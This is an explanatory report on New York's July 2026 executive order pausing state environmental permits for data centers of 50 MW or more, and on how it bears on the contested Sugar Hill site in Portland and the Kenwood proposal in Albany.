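# How New York's 2026 data center pause affected Albany, Portland and other local sites

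## What New York's July 2026 data center order pauses

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. No other state had imposed a statewide pause of this kind. That summer, there were proposals to build large data centers on the Kenwood property in Albany, the state capital, and on a former golf course in Portland, a town in Chautauqua County at the state's western end.

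Hochul's order halted one class of permits from one agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's note to clients in the industry, stresses that she did not ban new data centers. Headlines, such as the Associated Press's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), on News 12, made the order sound like a stop to all construction. Whether the order stops a given project depends on the project's electrical size, the permits it needs and how far its paperwork had got by a cutoff date in July.

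### Data centers, megawatts and the queue for power

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for storing, processing and sending data. The largest hold thousands of servers, which need a great deal of electricity and, according to News 12, a steady supply of water for cooling.

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power that measures how fast a facility draws electricity at a given moment. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a portable space heater draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so a data center running at 50 MW draws as much as some 33,000 space heaters. Running at that level all year, it would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. The law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026) says such a facility typically has a floor area of 150,000 square feet or more, which is over two and a half football fields. New York officials call anything of this size "hyperscale", though the industry often reserves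 that word for facilities above 100 MW.

Data centers have existed for decades, but the artificial intelligence boom brought facilities of a size, and at a speed, for which many utilities and regulators had not prepared, according to Randolph (2026) in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. The clearest measure of this in New York is the interconnection queue, the list of requests to connect to the high-voltage grid that the New York Independent System Operator runs. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) gives the figures that Hochul cited in the order. Data center requests totaled nearly 12 gigawatts as of May 2026, and more than 8 gigawatts of that, about two thirds, had arrived in 2025 alone. At 1,000 MW per gigawatt, the queue equaled about 240 facilities of 50 MW each. More than 130 data centers of all sizes already operate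 in the state, by the count of another law firm, Foley & Lardner. Developers drop some projects after requesting a connection, so the queue overstates what they will build.

State officials first treated this growth as a question of who pays for the grid. In January 2026 Hochul announced an initiative, Energize NY Development, to change how very large users of electricity connect to it. The following month the state's utility regulator, the New York Public Service Commission, opened a proceeding to carry out the initiative with its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026). Its stated aim was for projects such as data centers to pay "their fair share" of the costs they cause.

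In May, Hochul was still saying that where to put data centers was a local decision. On June 4, the Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, with a one-year moratorium that starts at 20 MW. Less than six weeks later, she signed an order with a 50 MW threshold. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the order as resulting from talks between the governor and the Legislature after the bill passed. An unnamed member of Hochul's staff, cited by Foley & Lardner, called the bill complicated and the order the fastest way to act while those talks continued. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached her desk in early December.

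At least part of Hochul's May position remained in place in July. The order has no effect on local approvals, so towns can still approve or refuse data centers.

### How to tell whether a project is on hold

The order works as a test with four questions:

1. Is the facility a data center that consumes, or can consume, 50 MW or more?
2. Is its main purpose something other than manufacturing, research, education or medical care?
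3. Does its construction or expansion need a discretionary permit from DEC?
4. Was the permit application still incomplete, or not yet filed, on July 14, 2026?

The pause applies only if the answer to all four questions is yes, in which case DEC must hold the application.

The size test is based on how much power a data center "can consume", so a developer who builds for 80 MW but plans to run at 40 MW for the first few years still meets it. Phillips Lytle notes that a group of facilities on contiguous sites counts as one data center, so a developer can't avoid the test by splitting a project into two 30 MW buildings on adjoining lots. A single 45 MW building on its own falls outside the pause, but Foley & Lardner warns developers who design for just under 50 MW that a later compromise between Hochul and the Legislature could lower the threshold to 20 MW.

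The exemptions depend on what the computers are mainly used for. A hospital system's own data center is exempt, as are certain academic research facilities, including Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. It is less clear whether a commercial facility that rents some of its servers to a university qualifies, since research or education must be the primary use.

Whether the pause applies to a project will often depend on whether the project needs a discretionary permit. A permit is discretionary when the agency can use its judgment to grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and ministerial when the agency must issue it to anyone who meets fixed requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those that may fall under the pause. The need for these permits depends as much on a project's land and design as on its size. A developer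 who wants to fill a wetland or pump from a lake needs DEC's approval, while one who builds on dry, cleared ground and buys city water may need much less from the agency. The environmental law group Earthjustice sees this as a serious gap. In a readMedia release, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), it warned that even the largest data centers can avoid state permitting, depending on where and how developers build or expand them. Lawyers for the industry read the order the same way: a facility of several hundred megawatts that needs only local approvals is outside the pause.

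If DEC had found a project's permit application complete before July 14, the review continues under the old rules. This finding means that the application contains everything DEC needs for a review. DEC makes it before weighing the merits, so it does not mean the permit will be approved. If a required study was still missing, DEC holds the application without granting or refusing it, and the developer cannot end the hold by submitting the study in August. DEC also holds new applications.

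The Legislature's bill would exempt projects already under construction when the law took effect from its moratorium, but DLA Piper found no such exemption in the order. A developer who has broken ground but still needs another discretionary permit from DEC could be held up partway through construction. The same could happen to an owner who wants to expand an existing data center, though centers already in operation can keep running.

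The cutoff also creates some legal risk for the state, because two similar projects can be treated differently only because of the date on a letter from DEC. Davis Wright Tremaine listed this among the questions still unsettled in July. The others were whether a governor has the authority to suspend permit processing by executive action, whether the order in effect makes new regulations without the required formal procedure, and whether developers with existing approvals or large investments have "vested rights", which are legal protections against rule changes made after they committed to a project. The firm did not predict that anyone would sue.

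During the pause, a town board can still rezone land for a data center, and a planning board can still review a site plan. Local approval does not exempt a project from the pause if it also needs a discretionary DEC permit. A town can also end a project by rejecting it, even if the project needs no DEC decision. Town meetings about data centers may therefore matter as much to residents after July 14 as before.

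### One year, or until the study is finished

Governor Hochul's office announced a pause on state environmental permits "for up to one year" in a press release that WebWire carried as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order itself has no one-year limit. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS), which works alongside the Public Service Commission, submits a final generic environmental impact statement and a statement of findings. Under the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), a generic impact statement covers a whole class of projects, in this case data centers across the state. Hochul set no deadline for DPS to finish the impact statement.

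Phillips Lytle noticed the mismatch on the day of the signing and expected it to cause uncertainty for developers. Under the order's text, DEC's hold lasts until DPS finishes its study, whether that takes ten months or two years, unless Hochul amends or withdraws the order. The "one year" in the press release is best read as the governor's estimate of how long the study will take.

### What Hochul told the agencies to do

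Besides pausing permits, the order makes a set of assignments, most of them about the grid. Several have firm dates, though the main study has none. Phillips Lytle and Davis Wright Tremaine between them describe the following assignments.

| Task | Who | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide environmental study | DPS | No date | Draft scope issued September 17; still a draft in mid-November |
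| Guidance on community benefits | Empire State Development | September 12, 2026 | Released September 15 |
| Working group on connecting data centers to the grid | DPS | September 12, 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Report on how utilities study data centers' effects on the grid | DPS and the owners of transmission lines | October 12, 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Technical conference on large users of electricity | DPS | December 31, 2026 | Held October 28 |
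| White paper proposing new connection rules | DPS | February 12, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Report on whether water withdrawal rules need changing | DEC | July 14, 2027 | Not yet due |

DPS must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, into which data center developers would pay. The fund is meant to protect other customers from the cost of grid upgrades, especially lines built for a data center that never opens or soon closes. According to DLA Piper, such a scheme might require developers to provide capital up front, use less power when supply is short, support new clean energy supply, and contribute to an insurance pool. The utilities' report has a federal counterpart. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered New York's grid operator and transmission owners to justify how they connect large users.

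None of this grid work depends on the permit pause. Hochul asked the working group to support the efficient connection of new large users, so while DEC holds permits, another part of the state government is supposed to make it easier for data centers to connect to the grid. This suggests the administration is more interested in getting better terms from data centers than in keeping them out.

The guidance on community benefits is the assignment most directly useful to a town board. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), gave its deadline as September 12, which Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, missed by three days. *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (Ward, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends local governments seek at least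 $1 million in community investment for each megawatt a data center demands. For the smallest facility under the pause, that comes to $50 million. The figure is a starting point for bargaining and has no legal force. The local news site FingerLakes1.com, in *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026), calls the framework voluntary. The framework also does not override local permitting, so a developer who offers the full sum gains no right to build.

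Hochul left tax changes to the Legislature. She said in July that she would seek to repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. Lawmakers could next consider a repeal in their session from January to June 2027.

### How far the statewide study had got

Because the pause ends with the study, the study's progress is the best guide to when DEC will start processing permits again. In December 2026 the study was still at an early stage. A SEQRA review begins with a finding that a proposed action may have significant environmental effects. The agency then writes a scope, which is a plan of what to investigate, and takes comments on it. Next, it issues a final scope and a draft statement, takes public comment and holds a hearing, and then issues the final statement and its findings.

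The Public Service Commission took the first step in the study on September 17, two months into the pause, by issuing a draft scope within the grid proceeding it had opened in February. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), the scope includes surface water and groundwater, floodplains, wildlife, farmland, historic resources, transportation, noise, odor, lighting, public health, community character and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The commission would look at construction and operation separately and compare alternatives, including taking no action. The process does not approve or reject particular sites. DEC will still have to decide each application when the study is done, though the findings may shape the conditions it attaches.

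Critics nonetheless call the plan too narrow. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used its page *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* to ask supporters to write to the commission, and complained in its model letter that the plan leaves out the environmental impacts of building and running data centers. That complaint seems to conflict with the list above. Earthjustice and 23 other groups wrote to the commission on November 4 with a more exact complaint that helps explain the disagreement. In their view, the draft defines the action under study as changes to the grid connection rules and attaches the long list of subjects to those changes.

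The choice of baseline matters because an environmental review measures an action against what would happen without it. The groups say the draft's "no action" case is one in which developers keep building data centers with no new safeguards. Measured against that, new connection rules will tend to look harmless or even helpful, and the commission might never add up the effects of the data centers themselves on lakes, neighborhoods and electric bills. The groups want a baseline with no new or expanded data centers. They also want defined roles for DEC and the Department of Health, because they say air pollution, water quality and noise lie outside a utility regulator's expertise, and they ask the commission to consider a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center. New York City also filed comments, which were milder in tone and asked for clarifications so that the study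 would properly cover cumulative effects, water, reliability and environmental justice.

The only technical conference on the schedule drew a similar objection. In a second release on readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), Earthjustice said that presenters on October 28 had assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040. On November 16, it asked the commission for another conference, on renewable energy. Its release still called the scope a draft.

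The length of the comment period is also in dispute. In an October 16 letter, which the New York State Senate published with *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for five public hearings around the state and a comment period of 120 days in all. That would have kept comments open until the middle of January 2027. The NRDC page listed November 4 as the deadline for its supporters, 48 days after the draft came out. A longer comment period would have let more residents take part, but it would also have lengthened the pause, which developers with held applications would mind and few supporters of a stricter law would. In early December, a little over seven months remained of the year Hochul had announced, and the draft statement, the hearing and the final statement were all still to come.

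## Portland residents' relief and the town board's case

By the time Hochul signed the order, residents of Portland had spent three months arguing with their Town Board about a data center that no developer had formally proposed. The site is the former Sugar Hill Golf Course, 44 acres near the Lake Erie shore at 7060 Route 5. Residents wanted the board to rule out a data center, but the board wanted to see a plan before deciding.

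### The golf course and the tax roll

The golf course closed in 2020, and by 2026 the grounds were overgrown. The course's owner, Four Winds of Lake Erie LLC, belongs to WEED Inc., a small publicly traded cannabis company in Tucson, Arizona. WEED first planned a "cannabis-friendly" lakefront resort there but never built it, according to *Cannabis Company Wants to Turn Former Golf Course in New York* (Young, 2026), an item on the data center site Baxtel.

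In November 2024, before anyone mentioned a data center, New York's parks department asked the Town Board about buying the golf course. Supervisor Richard Lewis was the first to oppose the sale, and the other members agreed with him. The Post-Journal's *Portland opposes state purchase of golf course* (2024) reports his reasons. About 58% of the town's properties already paid no property tax, including the large tract of Lake Erie State Park. Later reports put the exempt share at roughly half and also mention a state prison, the Lakeview Shock Correctional Facility. The golf course was bringing in $7,216.20 in town and county taxes and $13,328.36 for the Brocton Central School District, or $20,544.56 in all. If the state had bought the land and taken it off the tax roll, the remaining taxpayers would have had to make up that money.

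Lewis said that if the state wanted more tax-exempt land by the lake, it should consider sending the town a check every year. He thought housing would be a better use of the property. The town also had reason to worry about revenue, because it had failed to win a grant for a water project and the cost pushed its 2025 budget past the tax cap.

The amount at stake in 2024 was small, and several residents later said they would rather have paid it and had the park. But the episode shows that the board wanted taxable development at Sugar Hill more than a year before it heard about a data center.

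### A phone call and a resolution

Early in 2026, Lewis took a phone call about putting a data center on the property. Accounts differ on who called. The board later said it was a representative of Four Winds, and local reporters usually wrote that it was the owner. Margot Russell, citing the minutes of the March board meeting, described the caller as a realtor in her October opinion column for The Post-Journal, *Something smells funny at Sugar Hill in Portland* (2026). These may all be the same person, since a realtor can represent an owner, but the difference matters because a realtor trying to sell land may have no data center developer lined up. Russell reports that WEED had advertised the property for $2.1 million in December 2025, more than four times the roughly $477,000 it had paid.

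The board considered the idea on March 11 and unanimously passed a resolution, with one member of the public present. *Portland expresses support for proposed project at Sugar Hill* (Carmen, 2026) quotes the resolution as offering "general support for the concept of the project". The board reserved "full consideration" until it had more details, site plans and the results of regulatory reviews covering environmental effects, infrastructure and legal compliance. It also said it looked forward to working with the developer on "any zoning issues", which became important later because the town's zoning did not allow data centers.

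WKBW, a Buffalo television station that followed the dispute from April, described the vote as "general approval", a phrase the board also used in its written statement. According to the minutes the station quoted, Lewis felt a data center "would benefit the town as far as paying taxes", and the board supported "the idea of it" rather than a particular project.

The resolution changed no zoning and granted no permit, but the owner, WEED Inc., soon used it to promote the property. On April 1, three weeks after the vote, the company announced plans for a "data center campus" in a press release, *WEED Inc (OTCQB:BUDZ) Looks to Advance a High-Value AI Data Center Opportunity*. It listed "Municipal Support Established" among the investment highlights but named no developer, tenant or electrical capacity. In a second release on April 9, WEED Inc. (2026) described the property as "Approved for AI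 Data Room progress" by board resolution, which went well beyond what the board had voted for. In the same release, the company said advisers would consider a sale, a joint venture or a development partnership, but cautioned that it had made no decisions and might not complete any deal.

The board could fairly tell residents that it had approved nothing, but they could point out that the owner was already presenting the vote to investors as an approval.

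### Fifty people at the April meeting

On April 8, about 50 people came to a town hall that is often nearly empty. According to The Post-Journal's *Residents speak out against potential Portland data center*, roughly a dozen spoke for up to three minutes each, and the comments lasted more than 45 minutes. Near the end, one resident asked everyone who opposed a data center on the site to raise a hand, and nearly every hand went up.

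The first speaker, Planning Board chairman Dale Carlson, said he had known very little about data centers a month earlier and had been reading about them since the vote. He accepted that the artificial intelligence era needs them, but he wanted the town to count their costs as well as their tax revenue. He suggested a moratorium on applications while the town wrote proper zoning rules. In a social media post that spring, he called the petition against the project perhaps "a little premature" and urged residents to work with town leaders, which makes it harder to attribute his request for a moratorium to panic.

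Matthew Susskraut, a resident who became one of the most persistent speakers on the subject, cited the moratorium state lawmakers were then considering as a sign that towns should slow down. He asked why the board would go ahead before the state had finished its environmental studies, and what would protect residents from higher electric and water bills.

Julie Ormsby, who said she had worked in the energy sector for over 16 years, criticized the resolution's conditions. The board had made its support depend on compliance with existing law, but the state had not finished writing rules to protect other customers from a data center's costs, so compliance might do little to protect them. "There is no law. We will absorb that cost," she told the board. She would rather make up the lost tax on the golf course, spread across the town, than help pay for new power lines and electricity supply. The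 board had promised to review "infrastructure impacts", but a review would not determine who pays for them.

Mike Lee, a town board member in neighboring Pomfret, also asked for a moratorium and said the effect on energy costs would reach beyond Portland. A man who would live next to the site said his wife was expecting their first child and that he had "zero intention" of raising a child beside the building. The Dunkirk Observer's *Candidate wants pause for potential data center* reports that Carla Rodriguez, a candidate for the county legislature, later called publicly for a pause and a full environmental impact statement. The Portland board had already listed environmental assessments among its conditions, so its position on environmental review was fairly close to hers.

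### The petition and the residents' case

Kelly Perlette, a Portland resident, started an online petition, *Stop approval of possible AI data center on Lake Erie (Chautauqua NY)*. Two existing groups endorsed it, Citizens Against Wind Turbines in Lake Erie and Westfield Concerned and Informed Citizens. Within a week of the April meeting it had more than 2,200 signatures, according to The Post-Journal's *Petition opposes idea of data center*. It had over 3,100 by the May board meeting and more than 3,500 by July. People could sign from anywhere, so the total is a poor guide to opinion among Portland voters, but it does show that the dispute had spread well beyond the people who attend board meetings.

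Perlette wrote that Portland depends on tourism and farming, and that a very large, energy-intensive building on the lakeshore "clashes deeply with the spirit of our cherished town". She also cited strain on the electric grid, possible higher bills, construction traffic, and noise from cooling equipment, and asked how constant humming would affect two active eagle nests within a few miles. Jeffrey Botham, who lives near the site, told WKBW that he was also worried about the eagles, as well as noise, lighting and contamination of the lake.

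Some of these arguments rested on thin evidence. Perlette understated her own case when she said data centers use about 2% of the country's electricity. In The Post-Journal's *Area fully plugged in to data center debate* (2026), editor John D'Agostino cites a Rockefeller Institute of Government policy brief that gives a figure of about 4.4% for 2023. No data center had been designed for Portland, so nobody could say how much power or water one would use.

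People who lived outside Portland and had no vote there also worried about the lake. Mitchell Cummings lives miles away in Fredonia, where residents have received orders to boil their water. He told WKBW that his community expected to switch from a reservoir to lake water within a few years, and that he feared for the water's quality if a data center drew heavily on the lake. Whether that fear is justified depends on the data center's cooling system, where its water comes from and where the water goes afterward.

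Perlette also feared that a first data center would bring others, until the area became "an industrial corridor". D'Agostino's column gives this some support. He thought northern Chautauqua County, with its access to water, could attract data centers, and he named a former power station in Dunkirk and a 657-acre property in Sheridan as possible sites. But those properties lie outside Portland, so refusing a data center at Sugar Hill would not keep developers away from them.

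Residents also objected to the board's process. Perlette wanted no decision without "public consensus and thorough evaluation". Brian Okey, who had retired to Portland two years earlier, told WKBW that the proposal caught him and others "completely unaware". He learned about it from social media after the vote.

The Dunkirk Observer's opinion piece *PORTLAND* (2026) was kinder to the board on this point. It praised Lewis for disclosing the inquiry at a public meeting and in an interview, which it called "transparency at its finest". Both views have some merit. The board acted openly, and residents had time to object before any application arrived. But the board declared its support a month before it heard from the public. It could have announced the phone call in March and postponed the vote.

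Opposition in the town was broad but not total. Two residents who did not want to be named told WKBW they would support a data center if it went through the proper channels, helped local businesses and did not harm the area, but nobody made that argument at the board's meetings.

### The Grape Belt Community Group and the board's reply

A handful of residents formed the Grape Belt Community Group to fight the project. WKBW's reports differ on whether it formed before or after the March vote. WKBW's *Portland residents host meeting in opposition to potential data center project* covered the group's first public meeting, held on May 7 at Brocton Central School. Michelle Patterson, a member, said the ultimate goal was to stop the data center, but she also wanted to avoid hostility. She said that if the town needed a larger tax base, residents could work with the board to find more suitable projects.

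The group took that approach to the next board meeting, on May 13. Its speaker cited backup generator noise, strain on water supplies and heavy electricity use, and asked for the closest environmental and procedural scrutiny the law requires. The speaker said the group did not oppose economic development. Another resident, Eunice Schwartz, predicted that the public would pay for wider roads and for new power, sewer and water capacity. She also feared that the bees that pollinate the grapes would leave. She suggested dividing the land into 20 lots for million-dollar homes instead, close to what Lewis had wanted in 2024.

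More than 50 people attended that night, and the board gave its fullest defense during a discussion of about 35 minutes. The town cannot tax the state park or the prison, a problem the board's members didn't create. In a statement that board member Tammy Thompson had read aloud in April, the board argued that a stronger tax base "benefits all taxpayers in the community". On May 13 Thompson added that Portland rarely hears from companies that might invest there. "We are supposed to at least look at it," she said, according to The Post-Journal's *Portland Pushback Continues On Data Center*. In her view, the review process exists to weed out bad projects, and the board could not judge a project it had never seen.

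Thompson told residents that she had voted in March "not knowing much about what the data center does", WKBW reported. She also talked about what the town should do if "an $11 billion project" came along. The figure was hypothetical, and no plan with that budget existed. Lewis said the process was at "step negative one".

Not everyone accepted this. One person shouted that the board could be "bought", though nobody produced evidence of anything improper. Another resident thought the two sides were misunderstanding each other and blamed online misinformation for some of the fear.

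The board's case is reasonable but incomplete. A town loses little by listening to a proposal, and a board that turns away every unfamiliar business will struggle to lower taxes. But the board never estimated what a data center would pay in tax or what it would cost the town to serve, and it could hardly have done so without a plan. That is a good reason to wait for a plan before making a decision or declaring support.

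### Why the town attorney saw no need for a moratorium

Carlson's April request for a moratorium came up again in May and July, and each time residents got a legal answer. Joel Seachrist, the town attorney, said Portland's zoning law does not permit data centers in any district. Before one could be built, the Town Board would have to amend the law, and the project would need a special use permit, a public hearing on its site plans and a recommendation from the Planning Board. A moratorium, which would temporarily block approvals, "would be moot", Seachrist said, because Portland already could not approve a data center.

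Susskraut replied that in late 2025 the board had passed a moratorium on battery energy storage, large banks of batteries that store electricity for the grid, and asked why it would not do the same for data centers. Seachrist answered that the zoning law might have allowed battery storage when the board acted, so a company could have applied and possibly won approval, but that the law did not allow data centers.

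The distinction holds up in law, but the battery case weakens another of the board's arguments. Lewis repeatedly dismissed the data center question because "nothing is happening". At the hearing on the battery moratorium, according to The Post-Journal's *Portland enacts battery storage moratorium* (2025), a resident was worried by a flier about a possible project, and Lewis said he believed any plans for battery storage in the town had since been withdrawn. The board enacted that moratorium anyway.

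Seachrist was right that a data center application filed the next morning would have failed under the existing law, but residents worried that the board would change the law. In March, it had offered to help a developer with zoning. A moratorium could not have bound the board completely, because a board can usually repeal its own moratorium. But it would have put members on record against rezoning for a fixed period and given the Planning Board time to draft rules, which was Carlson's original idea.

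Minutes from the Town of York (2026), also in New York, describe a hearing on a proposed twelve-month local moratorium on data centers, meant to give the town time to study their effects and consider zoning changes. Hochul had already issued her order by then, but the minutes describe it as narrower than York's proposal because it covered only the largest facilities.

### No motion in July, then the governor's order

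About a dozen opponents came to Portland's July meeting, and public comment took less than nine minutes. The meeting was probably on July 8, six days before the order, since the board's earlier meetings had fallen on the second Wednesday of the month. Perlette asked the board to rescind the March resolution. Lewis told his colleagues he would entertain a motion, but none of them spoke, and the resolution stood.

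Lewis played down the resolution, saying in The Post-Journal's *Request to rescind Portland resolution ignored* that it "didn't have any teeth" and meant only that the board was open to looking at a proposal. If so, the town would have lost almost nothing by rescinding it. The board could still have considered any application, and the owner could no longer have cited the town's support when looking for investors. The members may have worried that a reversal would put off other businesses, but they gave no reason for their silence.

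Hochul signed her order on July 14, and WKBW went to Portland for reactions. Susskraut called it "an important first step in protecting communities like ourselves". He said he understood that artificial intelligence was not going away, but he accused the data center industry of "preying on small communities and rural areas". He most liked that the state now had to do research during the pause, and he hoped the findings might lead officials to extend it. He had already asked the board in April to wait for the state's studies.

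Barry Wells, who lives in Brocton, was warier. The moratorium sounded positive to him, "but I'd like to see it in writing". He thought decisions made in Albany mostly served New York City. He wanted a larger discussion, probably in the county legislature, that would let residents decide by a vote. He believed most people would oppose a data center if they understood what it does.

Wells was right to want the order's text, which lacks the one-year limit that Hochul's office had announced. The order also gives residents no vote. The steps Seachrist described for Portland don't include a popular vote either. Residents there can speak at hearings, but the Town Board decides whether to change the zoning.

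### What the order could have stopped at Sugar Hill

On July 14, there was no Portland project for the state to pause. The July newspaper report found that nobody had submitted plans to the Town Board "or any other entity involved in the process", so there was no DEC application to hold. The public record also listed no developer, tenant, building design or megawatt figure.

Without a figure in megawatts, nobody can say whether the order would cover the idea. The town's minutes describe a physical facility for computing and network equipment, which could be a data center of any size. WKBW called the project "hyperscale" from its first reports, and Hochul used the same word for what she was pausing, so it was natural for residents to assume that the two matched. The 44-acre site could fit a large data center or a much smaller one. Cuddy & Feder gives 150,000 square feet as the typical floor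 area for a 50 MW facility, which would take up about 8% of the land on a single story.

Russell raises the possibility of a smaller project. In December 2025, WEED announced a partnership with Remergify, a company that helps struggling businesses restructure and make money from their assets. Remergify has interests in proposed "micro-data centers", which would presumably be far below 50 MW. Russell found no proof that the company was involved in the Sugar Hill idea and left the question open.

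The owner's finances were a more immediate obstacle than the state. Equibles, a website that collects company filings, quotes WEED's quarterly report of May 15, in which the company acknowledged "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. The company's market value was about $3 million in late July. According to Russell, it had $1,066 in the bank on June 30, no revenue in the first half of the year and more than $1.4 million in liabilities. WEED could not have paid for a large data center itself, so it needed a buyer or a partner with money, but it had not named one.

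The order may have made Sugar Hill harder to sell for a data center of 50 MW or more, at least to a buyer in a hurry. Such a project now faces a hold of unknown length if it needs a discretionary DEC permit, and a lakeside site could well need one, for instance to draw cooling water from Lake Erie. However, no one has shown that a buyer walked away because of the order, and WEED had already gone more than three months without announcing a buyer when Hochul signed it.

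Portland residents had reason to be relieved, because they got a state study they had asked for and some protection against a large project that might arrive during the pause. The order did not cancel a project or change the March resolution.

Little has changed publicly since July. In September, the state released guidance for towns that might host data centers, as Beam (2026) reported for WKBW in *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. For a 50 MW project, the recommended sum would be more than 2,000 times the yearly tax on the golf course, but Portland's board has no developer to ask for it. In mid-October, Russell was still asking who was behind the proposal.

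The town's zoning law remains the strongest barrier at Sugar Hill because it excludes data centers of every size and does not expire. The Town Board can amend it during the state's pause, after a public hearing. The governor's order would not cover a buyer's 30 MW plan, but the buyer would need to persuade the same board that declined to rescind its support.

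## The uncertain status of the Kenwood proposal in Albany

Unlike the data center that Portland residents argued about for months, the Kenwood proposal in Albany has a developer. The EKG Group, a New York City company that owns the Kenwood property, asked for a grid connection there eight months before Hochul signed her order. It is hard to tell whether the order covers the project. EKG has given different figures at different times, and in August 2026 its representatives said they did not yet know how much power the data center would need.

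### A convent, a school and a failed redevelopment

The property covers 76 acres at 451 Southern Boulevard, on the southern edge of the city. Once owned by the Society of the Sacred Heart, a Catholic religious order, it was long the site of a convent with a Gothic abbey and a school called Kenwood Academy. *Kenwood plan falls short* (2026), an Albany editorial reprinted by the Star-Telegram, described the land as the best developable tract in the city.

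An earlier owner, Kenwood Commons LLC, bought the land for $18 million in 2017, according to the business news site Westfair Online. A year later it proposed a $500 million project with apartments, townhouses, hotels and an arts center. *Kenwood*, a timeline by the Historic Albany Foundation, a local preservation group, records the project's failure. The company sued the city, arguing that its building permit application did not need a Planning Board review. In 2019 it stopped work and abandoned the project, owing overdue taxes, millions of dollars in loans and $600,000 to at least 15 contractors.

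In 2020 the city spent $42,000 boarding up doors and windows that the company had left open, according to the Historic Albany Foundation's *Update on Kenwood / Sacred Heart Convent / Former Doane Stuart School* (2020). A lender sued to foreclose, and Kenwood Commons filed for bankruptcy two days before the foreclosure sale. Around 2023, a fire badly damaged the school and church buildings.

Albany residents have already seen one developer promise a $500 million project at Kenwood and leave behind empty buildings and an unpaid tax bill, so they have good reason to ask EKG for guarantees. The city also has reason to listen to anyone who can afford to build there.

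### How the plan changed

The earliest power figure comes from the grid operator's interconnection queue. Infrasure's *Kenwood Tech Center (NYISO-1754)*, a web summary of the project's queue record, shows that EKG entered the queue on November 11, 2025, with a request for 180 MW from a National Grid power line between Albany and Bethlehem. The page mistakenly describes the project as a power plant, but EKG wants to draw the 180 MW from the grid.

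The Albany editorial, written after the Legislature passed its bill on June 4, 2026, reported that EKG now said the data center could use 100 MW, less than it had said before. The data center would have 500,000 square feet in three buildings. *NYC developer in hot pursuit of Albany data center* (2026), published on June 29 in the real estate trade publication The Real Deal, put the project's cost at $570 million. That figure covered research labs, offices, 300 apartments and ground-floor shops as well as the data center, and the total could grow to $2 billion.

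By August, a month after the order, the proposed data center had shrunk to 250,000 square feet. EKG's representatives gave the new size at a public meeting covered by WAMC, Albany's public radio station, in *Kenwood data center developers try to assuage community concerns*.

| Date | Data center floor area | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 2025 | Not given | 180 MW requested | Infrasure |
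| June 2026, after the bill passed | 500,000 square feet | "Could use" 100 MW | Star-Telegram |
| June 29, 2026 | 500,000 square feet | Not given | The Real Deal |
| August 2026 | 250,000 square feet | Developers did not know | WAMC |

These figures are for different versions of the project, so the June cost and the November power request may not apply to the August plan. WAMC's report gives no reason for the smaller building. EKG may have cut the whole project, or it may have been describing a first phase. Its representatives did not announce a power figure below the order's 50 MW threshold. They would have had good reason to do so if the company was trying to get under that threshold, as the timing might suggest.

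EKG's subsidiary Guild Ventures, which is handling the development, has also advertised the land for other uses. CommercialCafe's *Kenwood Industrial Center*, a property listing updated on May 27, offered 570,900 square feet of warehouse, distribution and light industrial space, built to suit the tenant. Owners often market a site for several uses while their plans are unsettled. The listing matters mainly because EKG wants the land rezoned to "light industrial" for its data center.

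### The developer's case

Guild Ventures' director, Michael-Henry Elghanian (Elghanian-Krayem in The Real Deal), has made much of the public case for the project. He describes the property as a blight and says the company considered every possible use for it. When a resident suggested in June that the site should hold affordable housing instead of a data center, he answered that housing would not be financially viable because the site came without state or federal subsidies. The failure of the last owner, Kenwood Commons, gives his argument some support but doesn't prove that housing can't succeed there. Kenwood Commons was heavily in debt, and it had not sought tax breaks through the Albany Industrial Development Agency or acquired historic tax credits, either of which might have helped.

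At the August meeting, EKG's representatives tried to distinguish their project from the data centers people had seen in the news. They said its air-cooling system would not need much water. Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water, which can use a great deal of it. Air cooling avoids most of that use but usually takes more electricity, so the design addresses the complaint about water better than the complaint about power.

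The representatives also said that the data center would not raise other customers' rates because it would have its own electric meter. A separate meter would ensure that the data center paid for the electricity it used, but it would not determine who pays for new power lines or substations, or prevent a large new customer from pushing up the wholesale price of electricity for everyone. Elghanian had pledged in June that the project would not raise wholesale prices. Whether he can keep that promise depends partly on how much power the data center draws.

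The developers promise 300 housing units and expect the whole campus to employ the equivalent of 500 people full time, with the data center accounting for 125 to 175 of them. Both totals match the June figures, even though the data center is now half the size. The jobs total could plausibly stay the same because most of the jobs would be elsewhere on the campus, but that makes it heavily dependent on labs, offices and shops that EKG has yet to fill.

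Elghanian moved toward the residents on one point, a decommissioning bond, which is money a developer sets aside to clean up or convert a facility if its owner abandons it. After someone at the meeting suggested a bond, he said he was open to including one in the project's "community rights agreement" and that the cost should fall on "whoever made the profits from the venture". Hochul had raised the same idea a week earlier, recalling the former factories in her hometown of Buffalo. A large enough bond would address the fear that Kenwood's recent history has created, but Elghanian did not name an amount and has not yet committed the company to anything.

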